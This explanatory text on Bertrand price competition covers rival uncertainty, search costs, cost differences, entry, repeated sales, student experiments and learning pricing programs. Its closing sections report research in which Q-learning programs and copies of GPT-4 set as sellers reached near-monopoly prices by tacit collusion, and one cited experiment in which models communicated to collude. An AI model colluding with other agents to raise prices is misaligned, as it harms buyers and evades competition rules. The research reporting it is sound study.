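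Suppose the work costs a seller nothing, the buyer will pay up to 100, and each seller thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the buyer has also asked the other for a price. A seller who charges 100 makes the sale only when the buyer has not asked the other, so its expected profit is 20. That rules out an equilibrium at marginal cost, where a seller earns nothing. A rival could undercut any other fixed price, so both sellers randomise their prices.

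Every price that a seller uses must earn the same 20 on average. Let F(p) be the chance that a rival, if there is one, asks less than p. A seller who asks p gets the buyer if it is alone or if its rival asks more, so

p × [0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − F(p))] = 20.

This gives 1 − F(p) = 25/p − 0.25, which is 1 at a price of 20 and falls to 0 at a price of 100. The sellers therefore ask between 20 and 100. Nobody goes below 20, because even a certain sale would then earn less than 20. Sellers ask about 40.2 on average. A buyer with two offers takes the lower one and pays about 29.9 on average.

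The same calculation works for other probabilities. The lowest price is also what each seller expects to earn.

| Chance that the buyer has asked the rival too | Lowest price a seller asks | Average paid with one offer | Average paid with two offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 69.3 | 61.4 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 40.2 | 29.9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 25.6 | 16.5 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 4.7 | 1.9 |

Sellers don't know whether they face a rival, so a buyer with only one offer pays well below 100 on average, and a buyer with two offers pays more than cost. Both average prices fall smoothly towards zero as a rival becomes more likely. Bertrand's result is therefore a good approximation only when sellers are nearly sure they have competition.

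The number of sellers also matters again. With two possible rivals, each present with probability 0.8, a seller who asks 100 makes the sale only when both are absent, and so expects 4, compared with 20 when there is one possible rival. A third seller therefore helps the buyer, though much less than the second did. The published version of *Bertrand Competition Under Uncertainty* compares this steep decline with the work of Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss, who studied how many dentists, plumbers and similar businesses small American towns could support.

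How the buyer collects offers also matters. In open bidding, a seller who is alone can see it and charges 100, while two sellers bid each other down to zero. The buyer pays the same on average as with sealed quotes, but the price varies much more. The buyer does worse if the sellers each make one public offer in a fixed order. The first seller knows that the second, if it turns up, will take the sale by matching or beating any price above cost. At such prices, the first seller can make a sale only when there is no second seller, so it asks 100, and the second can then ask 100 as well.

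### When comparing prices costs something

The buyer may have only one offer because a second takes time or money to get. Suppose the buyer sees one seller's price for free and must spend 2 to see the other's. The good again costs 60 to supply, and the buyer expects both sellers to ask 60. The first seller can then ask 61, because a buyer who left would spend 2 to save 1. So 60 is not an equilibrium. If the buyer expects both sellers to ask 80, the first seller can ask 81, and the same reasoning applies at every price below 100.

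The only equilibrium price is 100, the price a single seller would charge. A seller would gain nothing by cutting its price from there, because a buyer who had come to it would have bought anyway, and one who had gone to the other seller would never hear of the cut. A buyer who expects 100 everywhere has no reason to look further and so never pays the search cost. *Firm pricing with consumer search* (Anderson and Renault, 2016) describes prices as ratcheting up in steps equal to the search cost. A search cost of a penny makes the steps smaller but leads to the same price.

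Economists call this the Diamond paradox, after Diamond's *A Model of Price Adjustment* (1971). In his model, each buyer visits one of many shops per period and either buys there or tries another in the next period. Because waiting is inconvenient, buyers accept a price slightly above what they expect to find next time. Shops raise their prices to that level, new buyers arrive expecting higher prices, and after a finite time the price reaches the level that maximises the shops' joint profit. Diamond noted that this result depends on his assumptions. If expensive shops lost customers in later periods, the price would be lower, but he did not think it could fall to the competitive level.

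With a buyer who wants one unit, this works only if the first price is free to see. If seeing that price costs something too, a buyer who expects to pay 100 for a good worth 100 won't look, and there is no sale.

The outcome is less extreme if the buyer must decide in advance how many quotes to request, as people often do with builders. Anderson and Renault set out a model of this kind by Kenneth Burdett and Kenneth Judd. In equilibrium, the buyer can request a second quote some of the time but not always, because if the buyer always did, both sellers would charge marginal cost and the second quote would be a waste of money.

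If the buyer requests a second quote two times in three, a seller who receives a request has a rival with probability 0.8. With no supply costs, prices are then the same as in the carpenter example, averaging 40.2 for one quote and 29.9 for the lower of two. If a second quote costs the difference, a little over 10, the buyer is indifferent between requesting one quote and two, and so is willing to randomize. If it costs 11 or more, then in the only equilibrium the buyer requests one quote and pays 100. That equilibrium also exists when quotes are cheaper, so the buyer may pay 100 simply because everyone expects it.

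With several buyers, the price depends on how many of them compare sellers. In the example with ten buyers and a cost of 60, suppose that two buyers never look at a second price and each goes to a different seller. Each seller can then earn 40 by charging its captive buyer 100, so it will not charge less than about 64.44, the price at which selling to that buyer and the eight who compare would also earn 40. Ellison's lecture slides *Consumer Search* describe a model in which some buyers compare at no cost and others have a search cost. Prices fall towards the sellers' cost as the share of buyers who compare at no cost grows. With very many sellers, however, prices approach the monopoly level, since no seller has much chance of being the cheapest.

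Sellers can also advertise their prices to the buyer. In an example from Anderson and Renault, each of two sellers can pay 5 to advertise, the good costs nothing to supply, and the buyer will pay up to 100. If both sellers always advertised, they would undercut each other to zero and lose the 5. If neither did, both would ask 100, and either could secure the sale by advertising a price of 99. In equilibrium, each advertises with 90% probability, at a random price between 10 and 100, and earns an expected profit of 5. As advertising becomes cheaper, prices fall toward marginal cost.

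### A buyer with a private taste

A buyer who sees both prices may still not take the lower one. Hotelling (1929), in *Stability in Competition*, pointed out that customers stay with a more expensive shop because it is nearer, because they like how it does business, or because the owner is "a fellow Elk or Baptist". He objected to earlier economists' assumption that a tiny price difference would move every buyer at once.

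If both sellers know the buyer's taste, a preference simply favours one of them. When the buyer would pay 10 more for seller 2's version, seller 1's price falls to 60 and seller 2 makes the sale at about 70. When the sellers don't know the taste, both can keep their prices above cost. Ellison gives a case in which the buyer loses something from a poor match with each product. Suppose the loss from each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, independently of the other. At equal prices, each seller then has an even chance of the sale. A seller who cuts its price by 1 wins over a buyer who preferred the rival by less than 1, which adds about one chance in twenty. It also gives up 1 on the sales it would have made anyway, which costs 0.50 on average. The two effects balance when

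(p − 60)/20 = 0.50,

or at a price of 70. With t as the largest possible loss, the price is marginal cost plus t/2. The buyer's unknown taste works here much as sellers' doubts about each other's prices did in the model of Andersson, Argenton and Weibull. It makes the chance of a sale change gradually, so a small cut no longer wins everything.

Hotelling made the same point with shops on a street. His street is 35 units long, with buyers spread evenly along it. Shop A stands 4 units from one end and shop B 1 unit from the other. Carrying the goods home costs a buyer 1 per unit of distance, and the shops have no costs. In equilibrium A charges 36 and takes in 648, while B charges 34 and takes in 578. To win the whole street, A would have to charge less than 4, so that even buyers next to B would walk the 30 units between the shops, and it would then take in less than 140. The prices would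 be the same with a single buyer whose address the shops didn't know. Each shop's share of the street would become its chance of making the sale.

A private taste also weakens the Diamond paradox, because it gives the buyer a reason to visit the second seller even when both are sure to charge the same. If the buyer in Ellison's example must spend 2.50 to learn each seller's price and how well its product suits, the equilibrium price is about 73.33. It would be 70 if comparison were free, and 100 if visits still cost 2.50 but the products were identical. The price climbs towards 80 as the cost of a visit approaches 10, and beyond that the buyer doesn't shop. Anderson and Renault report that when search is costly, greater differences in taste can at first lower prices, because more buyers search. Larger differences raise prices again, as buyers become attached to the products they prefer.

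## Sellers with unequal costs, hidden costs or entry costs

The rule that price equals marginal cost is ambiguous when the sellers' costs differ. Suppose seller 1 can supply the buyer for 50 and seller 2 for 60, and the buyer will pay up to 100. Undercutting stops at 60, because seller 2 can go no lower. Seller 1 then makes the sale at 60 and keeps 10. The buyer gains 40, the same as if both sellers had costs of 60.

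The competitive benchmark in this market is therefore the second-lowest cost. Adding a hundred sellers with costs of 60 would change neither the price nor seller 1's profit. A third seller with a cost of 55 would lower the price to 55, while one with a cost of 70 would have no effect. If seller 2's cost were above 100, it could not compete and seller 1 would charge 100. Jann and Schottmüller extend their proof to any number of sellers with unequal costs and find that the price never exceeds the second-lowest cost, even when a device recommends prices privately.

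### A problem with ties

If a coin toss breaks ties, it is not an equilibrium for both sellers to ask 60. Seller 1 would get the buyer half the time and earn 5 on average, but it could earn 9.99 by asking 59.99. Asking 59.99 isn't an equilibrium either, because 59.999 earns more. Herings, Saulle and Seel point out that no pair of fixed prices is an equilibrium when costs differ and tied sellers share the market.

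Textbooks usually avoid this problem by adjusting the model. If prices must be whole numbers, seller 1 can ask 59 and seller 2 can ask 60. If the buyer always picks the lower-cost seller in a tie, both can ask 60. Jann and Schottmüller adopt that tie-breaking rule, arguing that the buyer loses nothing by following it. Blume (2003), in *Bertrand without fudge*, calls the usual answers "awkward, inexact and sometimes wrong" and shows that the original game needs no adjustment.

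In Blume's equilibrium, seller 1 asks exactly 60 and seller 2 picks a price at random from a narrow range just above 60, say up to 64. Seller 1 gets the buyer and earns 10. If it asked 61, seller 2 would be cheaper a quarter of the time, and seller 1 would earn 11 × 0.75 = 8.25 on average. Seller 2 can't gain by changing its price, since it won't get the buyer at any price above 60 and would lose money at any price below. The range has to be narrow, because if seller 2 chose among prices up to 80, seller 1 could ask 65 and earn 11.25 on average.

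Seller 2 has no positive reason to behave this way, because it cannot make a profit whatever price it asks. If it always asked 100, seller 1 would raise its price. Blume also notes that similar strategies support any price between 50 and 60. For example, if seller 2 picks a price between 55 and 56, seller 1 does best to ask 55. But seller 2 would lose money if it made a sale at such a price, so its strategy is weakly dominated.

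Kartik proves that ruling out weakly dominated prices leaves only one outcome. Seller 2 then always asks more than 60, so seller 1 can sell for certain at 60 and never asks less. If seller 1 sometimes asks more than 60, seller 2 can earn a profit on average by asking just above 60, so it must earn one in equilibrium.

The earlier argument against random prices then applies with little change. If the sellers could tie at the highest price, one of them would gain by undercutting. If they could not, seller 1 would almost never sell at prices near the top of its range, so it would do better to ask 60 and earn a certain 10. Seller 1 therefore always asks 60.

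Kartik's proof determines what the buyer pays but not what seller 2 asks. *Further results on the Bertrand game with different marginal costs* (De Nijs, 2012) offers one way to select a single equilibrium. David Myatt and David Ronayne add a few captive customers, who look at only one seller, and let their number shrink to zero (190researchblog summarises their paper in *Revisiting Bertrand Competition with Captive Customers*). Seller 1 still sells at the second-lowest cost, but the losing sellers always ask more than their own costs and sometimes ask the monopoly price. In the example, seller 2 asks more than p with probability 10/(p − 50), for prices from 60 up to 100. It asks 100 one time in five, and about 76 on average.

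Learning programs may not bring the price to the second-lowest cost. In simulations for *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, two programs set prices of up to 1 for ten million rounds. One had no costs. When the other's cost was 0.5, the zero-cost seller's most frequent price was close to 0.5. When the other's cost was 1, that price was about 0.8, and it shifted with how fast either program learned. A seller with a cost of 1 loses nothing by asking 0.8 while its rival asks less, because it makes no sale, which may be why the price stayed below 1.

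### Committing first

A better product works like a lower cost. If the buyer would pay 10 more for seller 1's product, seller 1 earns 10, even if it has to post its price first. Babaioff, Grofman and colleagues (2026) show in *On Competing Sellers with Substitutable Goods* that seller 1 can often do better by committing first to a menu of lotteries, each giving the buyer some chance of getting the product.

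Suppose supply costs nothing, both products are worth 100 and the buyer has to visit seller 1 first. Under seller 1's best menu of lotteries, the buyer pays seller 1 about 37 for a 63% chance of getting the product, and buys from seller 2 for 100 if the lottery fails. Seller 2 also earns about 37 on average. If seller 2 cut its price, the buyer would choose a cheaper lottery with a smaller chance of winning, and seller 2 would sell more often. Seller 1 designs the menu so that these extra sales never make up for the lower price.

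If the buyer can visit the sellers in either order, seller 1 still gains by committing first unless its product is worth more than about 3.15 times as much as seller 2's. It earns revenue even when its product is the worse one. But if both sellers choose their menus at the same time, Babaioff and colleagues prove that every equilibrium in which neither seller randomizes between menus gives the same revenues as ordinary Bertrand competition.

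### When each seller knows only its own cost

Builders quoting for a job rarely know each other's costs. Spulber (1995), in *Bertrand Competition When Rivals' Costs Are Unknown*, finds that sellers in this position price above marginal cost and expect a profit. When a single buyer wants one unit, the game is a sealed-bid tender, in which sellers submit prices and the lowest wins.

Suppose there are n sellers, each with a cost that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the buyer will pay up to 1. Suppose also that every rival with a cost of x asks x + (1 − x)/n. The chance that one such rival asks more than p is n(1 − p)/(n − 1). A seller with cost c who asks p has to beat all n − 1 rivals, so its average profit is

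(p − c) × [n(1 − p)/(n − 1)]ⁿ⁻¹.

A slightly higher price increases the margin but reduces the chance of winning. The two effects balance when (n − 1)(p − c) = 1 − p, which gives

p = c + (1 − c)/n.

This is also the rule the rivals follow, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to follow it. If a seller assumes that it has the lowest cost, the next-lowest cost will be higher by (1 − c)/n on average. Each seller therefore sets its price at its best estimate of the second-lowest cost.

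| Number of sellers | Price asked by a seller with a cost of 0.4 | Average price paid | Average cost of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The average price is 2/(n + 1), so it is 2/3 with two sellers and 1/3 with five. The number of sellers matters again, partly because a larger group is more likely to include a seller with a low cost and partly because each seller accepts a smaller margin. How much it matters depends on how widely costs vary. If costs lay between 59 and 61, the average price with two sellers would be 60.33, and Bertrand's result would be nearly right.

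Spulber attributed the higher price to the sellers' ignorance of each other's costs. *Bertrand under Uncertainty* (Lagerlöf, 2016) shows that it results from the differences in cost. If everyone knew all the costs, the price would still average 2/(n + 1), because it would equal the second-lowest cost. Lagerlöf credits Hansen with showing in 1988 that keeping costs secret even lowers the average price when buyers purchase more at lower prices.

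Secrecy does raise the price when the sellers' costs depend on the same unknown facts. Suppose two sellers have the same cost, the average of two figures between 0 and 1, and each knows only one figure. If both knew both figures, they would undercut each other down to their cost, which is 0.50 on average. When each knows only one, they ask the same prices as in the two-seller tender above, and the buyer pays 0.67 on average. If there are three sellers and the cost is the average of three figures, the winner can lose money. A seller who sees a figure of 0 asks 0.44, which is less than its cost if the other two figures average more than 0.67.

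### Paying to take part

Sellers often have to spend money before they can name a price, whether to draw up a bid or, if they compete on quality, to develop the product. Suppose both sellers again have costs of 60, and each must also spend 1 to take part, which it can't get back. Seller 1 decides first whether to enter. If seller 2 also entered, the price would fall to 60 and seller 2 would lose its 1, so it stays out. Seller 1 charges 100 and earns 39.

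Stiglitz (1987), in *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition*, proves that this is the only equilibrium in which each seller's plan makes sense at every stage, for any positive entry cost below the monopoly profit. He was answering economists such as William Baumol, who had argued that the threat of a new competitor could keep a single seller's price down. Their argument works if a newcomer can take the customers and recover its outlay when it leaves. Stiglitz observes that an airline can resell its planes but can't recover what it spent on advertising and route planning.

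A newcomer also decides whether to enter based on the price it expects after entry, not the current price. The prospect of fierce competition between two sellers therefore protects a lone seller by discouraging entry. Bertrand's claim that two sellers are enough assumes that both have already paid the cost of entry.

The outcome is less certain if the sellers decide at the same time whether to enter. *A Dynamic Model of Bertrand Competition with Entry* (Elberfeld and Wolfstetter, 1996) studies the equilibrium in which every possible seller enters with the same probability. Sellers see who has entered before they set prices, unlike the carpenter who didn't know whether he had a rival. Suppose entry costs 10, and a seller earns 40 before that cost if it is alone and nothing otherwise. It is then willing to choose at random whether to enter only if it has a one-in-four chance of being alone.

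| Possible sellers | Chance that each enters | Nobody enters | One enters, price 100 | Two or more enter, price 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6.25% | 37.5% | 56.25% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 14.3% | 21.4% | 35.7% | 42.9% |

More possible sellers make competition less likely, because each becomes more reluctant to enter. The buyer gains only when at least two enter, so its average gain falls from 22.5 with two possible sellers to about 17 with ten. Elberfeld and Wolfstetter conclude that a buyer running such a tender does best with exactly two possible sellers.

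Differences in cost make entry more attractive. In the tender with costs between 0 and 1, a seller who doesn't yet know its own cost expects to earn 1/6 if there are two sellers, 1/12 if there are three and 1/20 if there are four. If sellers decide in turn and entry costs 0.06, three enter.

### Getting a second seller to take part

The buyer can pay a rival to enter. In the example with an entry cost of 1, a buyer who offers seller 2 slightly more than 1 to take part will see the price fall from 100 to 60. If seller 1 foresaw this, it would also want its entry cost covered before entering, so the buyer might spend about 2 to save 40. Stiglitz points out that worthwhile entry need not pay for itself here, because the benefit goes to the buyer, so the usual objection to such subsidies fails. He still doubts that governments should subsidise entry in general, since every newcomer would claim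 to deserve a subsidy.

Stiglitz also considers a legal minimum price. If it is set a little above 62, both sellers enter and ask that price. Each sells half the time at a margin of just over 2, which covers its entry cost. The buyer pays about 62 instead of 100, but only if the government knows the sellers' costs well enough to choose the right minimum. A buyer who knew the costs equally well could get about the same price from seller 1 alone by refusing to pay more than 62, if seller 1 believed the refusal.

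Many governments instead cancel a tender that attracts too few bids. Ma, Marmer and Xu (2025), in *Managing Procurement Auction Failure*, report that Czech law has required at least two bidders since a 2012 reform, and that China requires three qualified bids. In the example, such a rule would leave the buyer with no offers, because a lone seller would get no contract and two sellers would bid the price down too far to recover their entry costs.

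Ma and colleagues find a similar breakdown when sellers have private costs and can estimate them before paying to bid. If the estimates are accurate, the seller that is only just willing to bid has the highest cost of any bidder. It can win only when nobody else bids, and then the government cancels the tender. That seller therefore stays out, the same reasoning then applies to the seller with the next-highest cost, and eventually nobody bids.

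They fitted their model to tenders for highway maintenance in Texas from 2001 to 2003. They estimate that a tender with 9 to 12 possible bidders fails 44–51% of the time under a two-bid rule and 23–26% under a price ceiling. The ceiling also lowers expected costs by 2.0–3.7% of the state engineers' estimate. These estimates assume that Texas was in effect applying a two-bid rule. The evidence for this is that only 13 tenders in the data, about 2%, had a single bidder, when the bidders' behaviour implied that 28–30% of tenders with 9 to 12 possible bidders should have. The two-bid rule can fail less often than a strict ceiling when sellers know little about their costs before they pay to bid.

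Bhattacharya, Roberts and Sweeting (2014), in *Regulating bidder participation in auctions*, study a buyer who first auctions the right to bid and then holds the tender among the winners, so that neither too many nor too few sellers pay to take part. Using data on bridge-building contracts in Oklahoma and Texas, they predict that this two-stage procedure would be more efficient than letting anyone enter, though the advantage depends on how much sellers know about their costs beforehand.

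## Repeated sales and laboratory tests

Undercutting is always profitable in the one-sale game because the rival cannot respond later. If the same two sellers will meet again next month, each has to weigh the profit from a price cut against what the rival will charge afterwards.

### When the sellers will meet again

Suppose a new buyer arrives each month and, as before, each seller has a cost of 60 and the buyer will pay at most 100. Both sellers ask 100, so each gets the buyer half the time and earns 20 a month on average. Each also plans to ask 60 in every later month if the other ever asks less than 100. A seller who asks 99.99 then earns almost 40 that month and nothing afterward.

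The choice depends on the seller's discount factor, d, which is the value today of a profit of 1 next month. Staying at 100 is worth 20 + 20d + 20d² and so on, which adds up to 20/(1 − d). Undercutting does not pay if

20/(1 − d) ≥ 40,

which means that d must be at least 1/2. Each seller has to value next month's profit at half of this month's or more. The risk that no more buyers will come also lowers d. If there is a one-in-three chance each month that the current buyer is the last, d cannot be higher than 2/3 however patient the seller is.

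With n sellers, each earns 40/n by staying at 100, while an undercutter still takes almost 40. The condition becomes

d ≥ 1 − 1/n,

or 2/3 for three sellers and 0.9 for ten. Fonseca and Normann (2013), in *Excess Capacity and Pricing in Bertrand-Edgeworth Markets*, derive the same condition for markets in which any one seller can serve every buyer.

The threat to ask 60 is believable, because a seller whose rival asks 60 can do no better than ask 60 too. The sellers need no agreement, and economists call this way of sustaining high prices tacit collusion. The margin cancels out of the condition, so sellers patient enough to hold the price at 100 could also hold it at 61 or 85. Both asking 60 every month is also still an equilibrium. This is a case of the folk theorem, by which sufficiently patient players can sustain infinitely many outcomes. The theory therefore can't be used to predict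 which price the sellers will reach.

The arrangement fails if both sellers know which buyer is the last. If it is the twelfth, they will undercut each other to 60 for that buyer. Neither then has anything to lose by undercutting for the eleventh, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier buyer. Secret prices also make the arrangement hard to sustain, because a seller who asks 100 and loses the buyer can't tell whether it lost the coin toss or the rival asked 99. If it starts a price war after every lost sale, the war will begin almost at once, and if it never does, the rival can undercut without being punished.

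Limited capacity can make collusion easier. For example, three sellers with no costs might each be able to serve 45 of 100 buyers who will pay up to 100. At a common price of 100, each seller serves about 33 buyers. One that undercuts gains only about 12 more, because it can serve only 45. In the price war that follows, each seller's average profit drops to what 10 buyers would pay at 100, since the other two can serve only 90 between them. Undercutting therefore gains a seller the profit from about 12 buyers now but loses the profit from about 23 in every later period, which is worthwhile only if d is below 1/3. Fonseca and Normann prove that the threshold in such markets is 1/n, so an extra seller makes collusion easier to sustain as long as the other sellers together still cannot serve every buyer.

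### One contract instead of twelve

A single repeat buyer can break the sellers' collusion by buying less often. Suppose the buyer needs one unit a month and both sellers have a monthly discount factor of 0.9, well above 1/2. If the buyer asks for prices each month, the sellers can hold the price at 100, and a year's supply costs 1,200.

The buyer now offers a single contract for all twelve units, which cost 720 to supply. If both sellers ask 1,200, each earns 240 on average. A seller who asks 1,199 wins the contract and earns 479. The rival can retaliate only when the next contract comes up a year later, and a profit then is worth 0.9¹², or 0.28, of the same profit now. That is less than 1/2, so both sellers undercut and the price falls to 720.

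If each contract covers L months, dᴸ replaces d in the condition. When d is 0.9, two sellers can sustain the high price with six-month contracts, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53, but not with seven-month contracts. With three sellers, four-month contracts are long enough to prevent it. If the sellers are more patient and d is 0.99, two of them can sustain the high price with any contract shorter than 69 months.

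The method works only if the buyer knows its needs in advance and each seller can fill the whole order. If one seller can't, its rival has no reason to undercut. Twelve separate buyers who each want one unit can't use the method unless they buy together.

### Students as sellers

Economists have tested these predictions by paying students to act as sellers. Dufwenberg and Gneezy (2000), in *Price competition and market concentration*, designed a game to make Bertrand's result as likely as possible. Each student in a group chose a whole number from 2 to 100. The student with the lowest number won that many points, tied students split them, and everyone else got nothing. A hundred points were worth five Dutch guilders, about three dollars. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 2. Choosing 2 always earns something, so it is not weakly dominated, whereas pricing at marginal cost is weakly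 dominated in the standard game.

Each session had ten rounds. In every round, a student monitor drew slips from a box to match the students at random into groups of two, three or four, and wrote the results on a blackboard. This gave the students practice but made it hard to reward or punish a particular rival. Dufwenberg and Gneezy ran two sessions of each version, and the table gives each session's average winning price.

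| Sellers in each group | Students in the session | Winning price, round 1 | Winning price, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 29.7 and 23.0 | 37.8 and 36.0 |
| 2 | 24 | 10.4 and 7.4 | 20.5 and 24.3 |
| 3 | 12 | 21.5 and 16.5 | 5.3 and 3.2 |
| 4 | 12 | 24.0 and 6.3 | 2.0 and 2.4 |

With three or four sellers, the winning price came close to 2 by the end. With two, it fell during the early rounds and then rose again. One student in a two-seller session asked 2 in all ten rounds, but this did not bring the others' prices down. Total earnings averaged 138 points in the two-seller sessions of twelve students, compared with 43 with three sellers and 48 with four.

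Even with more sellers, the result holds only for winning prices. In one four-seller session, six of the twelve students asked 100 in the fifth round, apparently hoping that others would follow, and the average winning price rose to 28 before collapsing. Many losing prices were still far above 2 in the last round.

### Capacity, fixed rivals and ties

Fonseca and Normann kept the same groups of students together throughout a session. Supply cost nothing, and 300 simulated customers each bought one unit at the lowest available price if it was no more than 100. The students played at least 30 periods, and after that each period had a five-in-six chance of leading to another. That chance is well above the thresholds for collusion, so in theory every group could have held the price at 100.

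The table gives the average price that buyers paid from the eleventh period onwards, across six groups in each setting. The predicted price is the average price in the one-sale equilibrium, where sellers with limited capacity choose their prices at random.

| Sellers | Units each could supply | Predicted price | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 175 | 84.3 | 85.0 |
| 2 | 201 | 69.1 | 78.4 |
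| 2 | 225 | 55.2 | 60.5 |
| 2 | 250 | 40.2 | 54.0 |
| 2 | 300 | 0 | 40.5 |
| 3 | 116 | 70.0 | 73.5 |
| 3 | 134 | 37.0 | 64.7 |
| 3 | 150 | 0 | 41.7 |

More capacity lowered the price, but by less than the theory predicts. At roughly the same total capacity, three sellers charged 11 to 19 less than two sellers did. Successful collusion was rare. In the two-seller markets, both sellers asked 100 in only 3% of periods, mostly in a single group. In the three-seller markets, the three sellers never all did.

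Prices looked more like Edgeworth cycles. One student in a market with 225 units each explained that when her rival's price fell to about 30, she raised hers back to 100 and sold to the 75 customers her rival couldn't serve. That brought in 7,500, compared with 5,550 from undercutting at 20.

Similar cycles appeared even where capacity was too large to matter. Fonseca and Normann point out that a seller who earns nothing at a price of zero loses nothing by jumping back to 100. They cite an experiment in which a minimum price made average prices fall, because sellers then had something to lose by leaving the equilibrium. The lack of a minimum above zero may explain why their three sellers charged about 42, while Dufwenberg and Gneezy's three sellers, who couldn't go below 2, ended between 3 and 5. The experiments also differ in whether students kept the same rivals, so the comparison can't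 show that the minimum price caused the difference.

Orland (2025), in *Sharing rules in Bertrand duopolies with increasing returns*, tested preregistered hypotheses about whether the treatment of ties affects collusion. In Potsdam, 100 students in 50 fixed pairs set prices from 0 to 9, in steps of 0.25, for 40 periods. Total sales were 17 minus the price. A seller with any sales paid a fixed 25 plus 1 per unit, so sellers who split the market at a tie both paid the fixed cost, as in Hoernig's example. In half the pairs, tied sellers split the market. In the other half, the computer picked one of them at random to serve everyone, as a single buyer would.

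Orland expected higher prices when one seller took everything, because the two sellers then bear only one fixed cost between them. At the best collusive price, each seller would earn 0.50 euros a period on average, compared with 0.18 euros if they split the market. The students did tie more often when one seller took everything, in 28% of periods compared with 14%, but seldom at high prices. The average market price was 4.89 when one seller took everything and 5.34 when tied sellers split the market, and the registered test did not support Orland's prediction. Both prices are well above the one-sale prediction of about 3 and far below the 9 that a lone seller would charge.

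A few pairs took turns instead. One student asked 9.00 while the other asked 8.75, and they swapped roles in the next period. They did this in about 9% of periods when ties split the market and 5% when one seller took everything. Most students reacted to the last result. About 70% of those who had just lost the sale cut their price, and more than half of those who had just won raised it.

### Why two students charge more than the theory predicts

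Researchers have offered three main explanations for the high prices with two sellers. The students may be cooperating tacitly, they may not yet have learned the game, or each may suspect that the other will make a mistake.

Random matching tests whether cooperation keeps prices high, since a student who is undercut will probably face someone else in the next round. Prices in Dufwenberg and Gneezy's two-seller groups still stayed high. They report that Fouraker and Siegel found much the same in 1963 with fixed groups. With twelve people in a session, a student could still have hoped to build a reputation. In sessions of 24, prices were lower but still ten times the equilibrium price. Students in these larger sessions set lower prices from the first round, so the difference between session sizes may partly reflect who took part.

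When sellers know how many rounds they will play, cooperation should weaken as the end approaches, and prices in Orland's fixed pairs did rise and then fall. But in one of Dufwenberg and Gneezy's two-seller sessions, the winning price was highest in the tenth and final round, which is hard to explain by cooperation that depends on future rounds.

Inexperience alone explains little about the two-seller markets. Prices there should have kept falling with practice, as they did with three and four sellers.

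Dufwenberg and Gneezy suggest that a little doubt about a rival matters much more when a seller has only one. Suppose each rival has a 5% chance of carelessly asking 100 and otherwise asks 2. Against one rival, a student who asks 99 wins 5% of the time and earns 4.95 on average, while one who asks 2 earns 1.05. Against two rivals, a student who asks 99 wins only if both are careless and earns 0.25 on average, while one who asks 2 earns 0.70. Asking 99 becomes the better choice when each rival's chance of being careless is about 1% with one rival, but nearly 9% with two.

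This explains why a third seller makes such a difference, and it holds even if the students never meet again. It doesn't fully explain what they did, because most students in the two-seller groups asked neither 2 nor 99. Once students ask 99, their rivals would do better to ask 98, and the calculation changes. Dufwenberg and Gneezy offer this explanation as an illustration, not as a model that fits their data.

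### Programs that learn to set prices

Researchers can test the same explanations more directly on software, because they can remove a program's memory or change the weight it gives to future profit. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) did this with Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error.

Each of their programs could choose among 15 prices. It kept a table with an entry for each price after each possible pair of prices in the previous period, 3,375 entries in all. Each entry estimated the profit from charging that price now plus the discounted profit from later periods. After each period, the program moved the entry it had just used part of the way towards the latest profit plus 0.95 times the highest entry for the new pair of prices. At first it chose prices at random, and it gradually came to choose the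 price with the highest entry almost every time.

The sellers' products were similar but not identical, so the competitive price was about 1.47 when the cost was 1. A single owner of both products would have charged about 1.9. Calvano and colleagues report profits on a scale from 0% at the competitive level to 100% at the monopoly level. Two programs averaged 85% over 1,000 sessions, while three averaged 64% and four averaged 56%. Nobody had instructed the programs to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices.

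High prices might only mean that the programs had learned badly. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, and both then climbed back to the old level, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first program's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the researchers reduced the weight on future profit from 0.95 to 0.35, the programs' gain fell to 16%, about 12 points of which could come from the coarse steps between prices. Programs with no memory of past prices also charged close to the competitive price. These results are good evidence that the programs' high prices depended on punishment, as in the theory of repeated sales.

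With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, or about nineteen months for a seller that changed its price every minute. They began to raise their prices much earlier than that. The two programs also trained against each other in a market that never changed.

### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each copy received its own sales and profits and both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, along with the notes it had written in the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention that the competitor was a computer.

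Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the model should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. A seller could choose the first wording without intending to collude.

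A possible reason appears in the models' notes, where 221 of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. What a model writes may not reflect what determines its price, so Fish and colleagues went back to an early period, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set the price again. Prices rose substantially. They fell by about 5% of the monopoly margin when the sentence was about undercutting instead.

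GPT-4 is an old model, but the results also hold for GPT-5.2, according to an August 2026 revision of the study. The revision cites an experiment by Andon Labs (2026) in which models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Evidence from actual sellers is harder to get, because firms rarely disclose how they set prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations with falling profits might be more likely to buy software, which would distort a simple comparison, so the researchers used the decisions of each brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt it.

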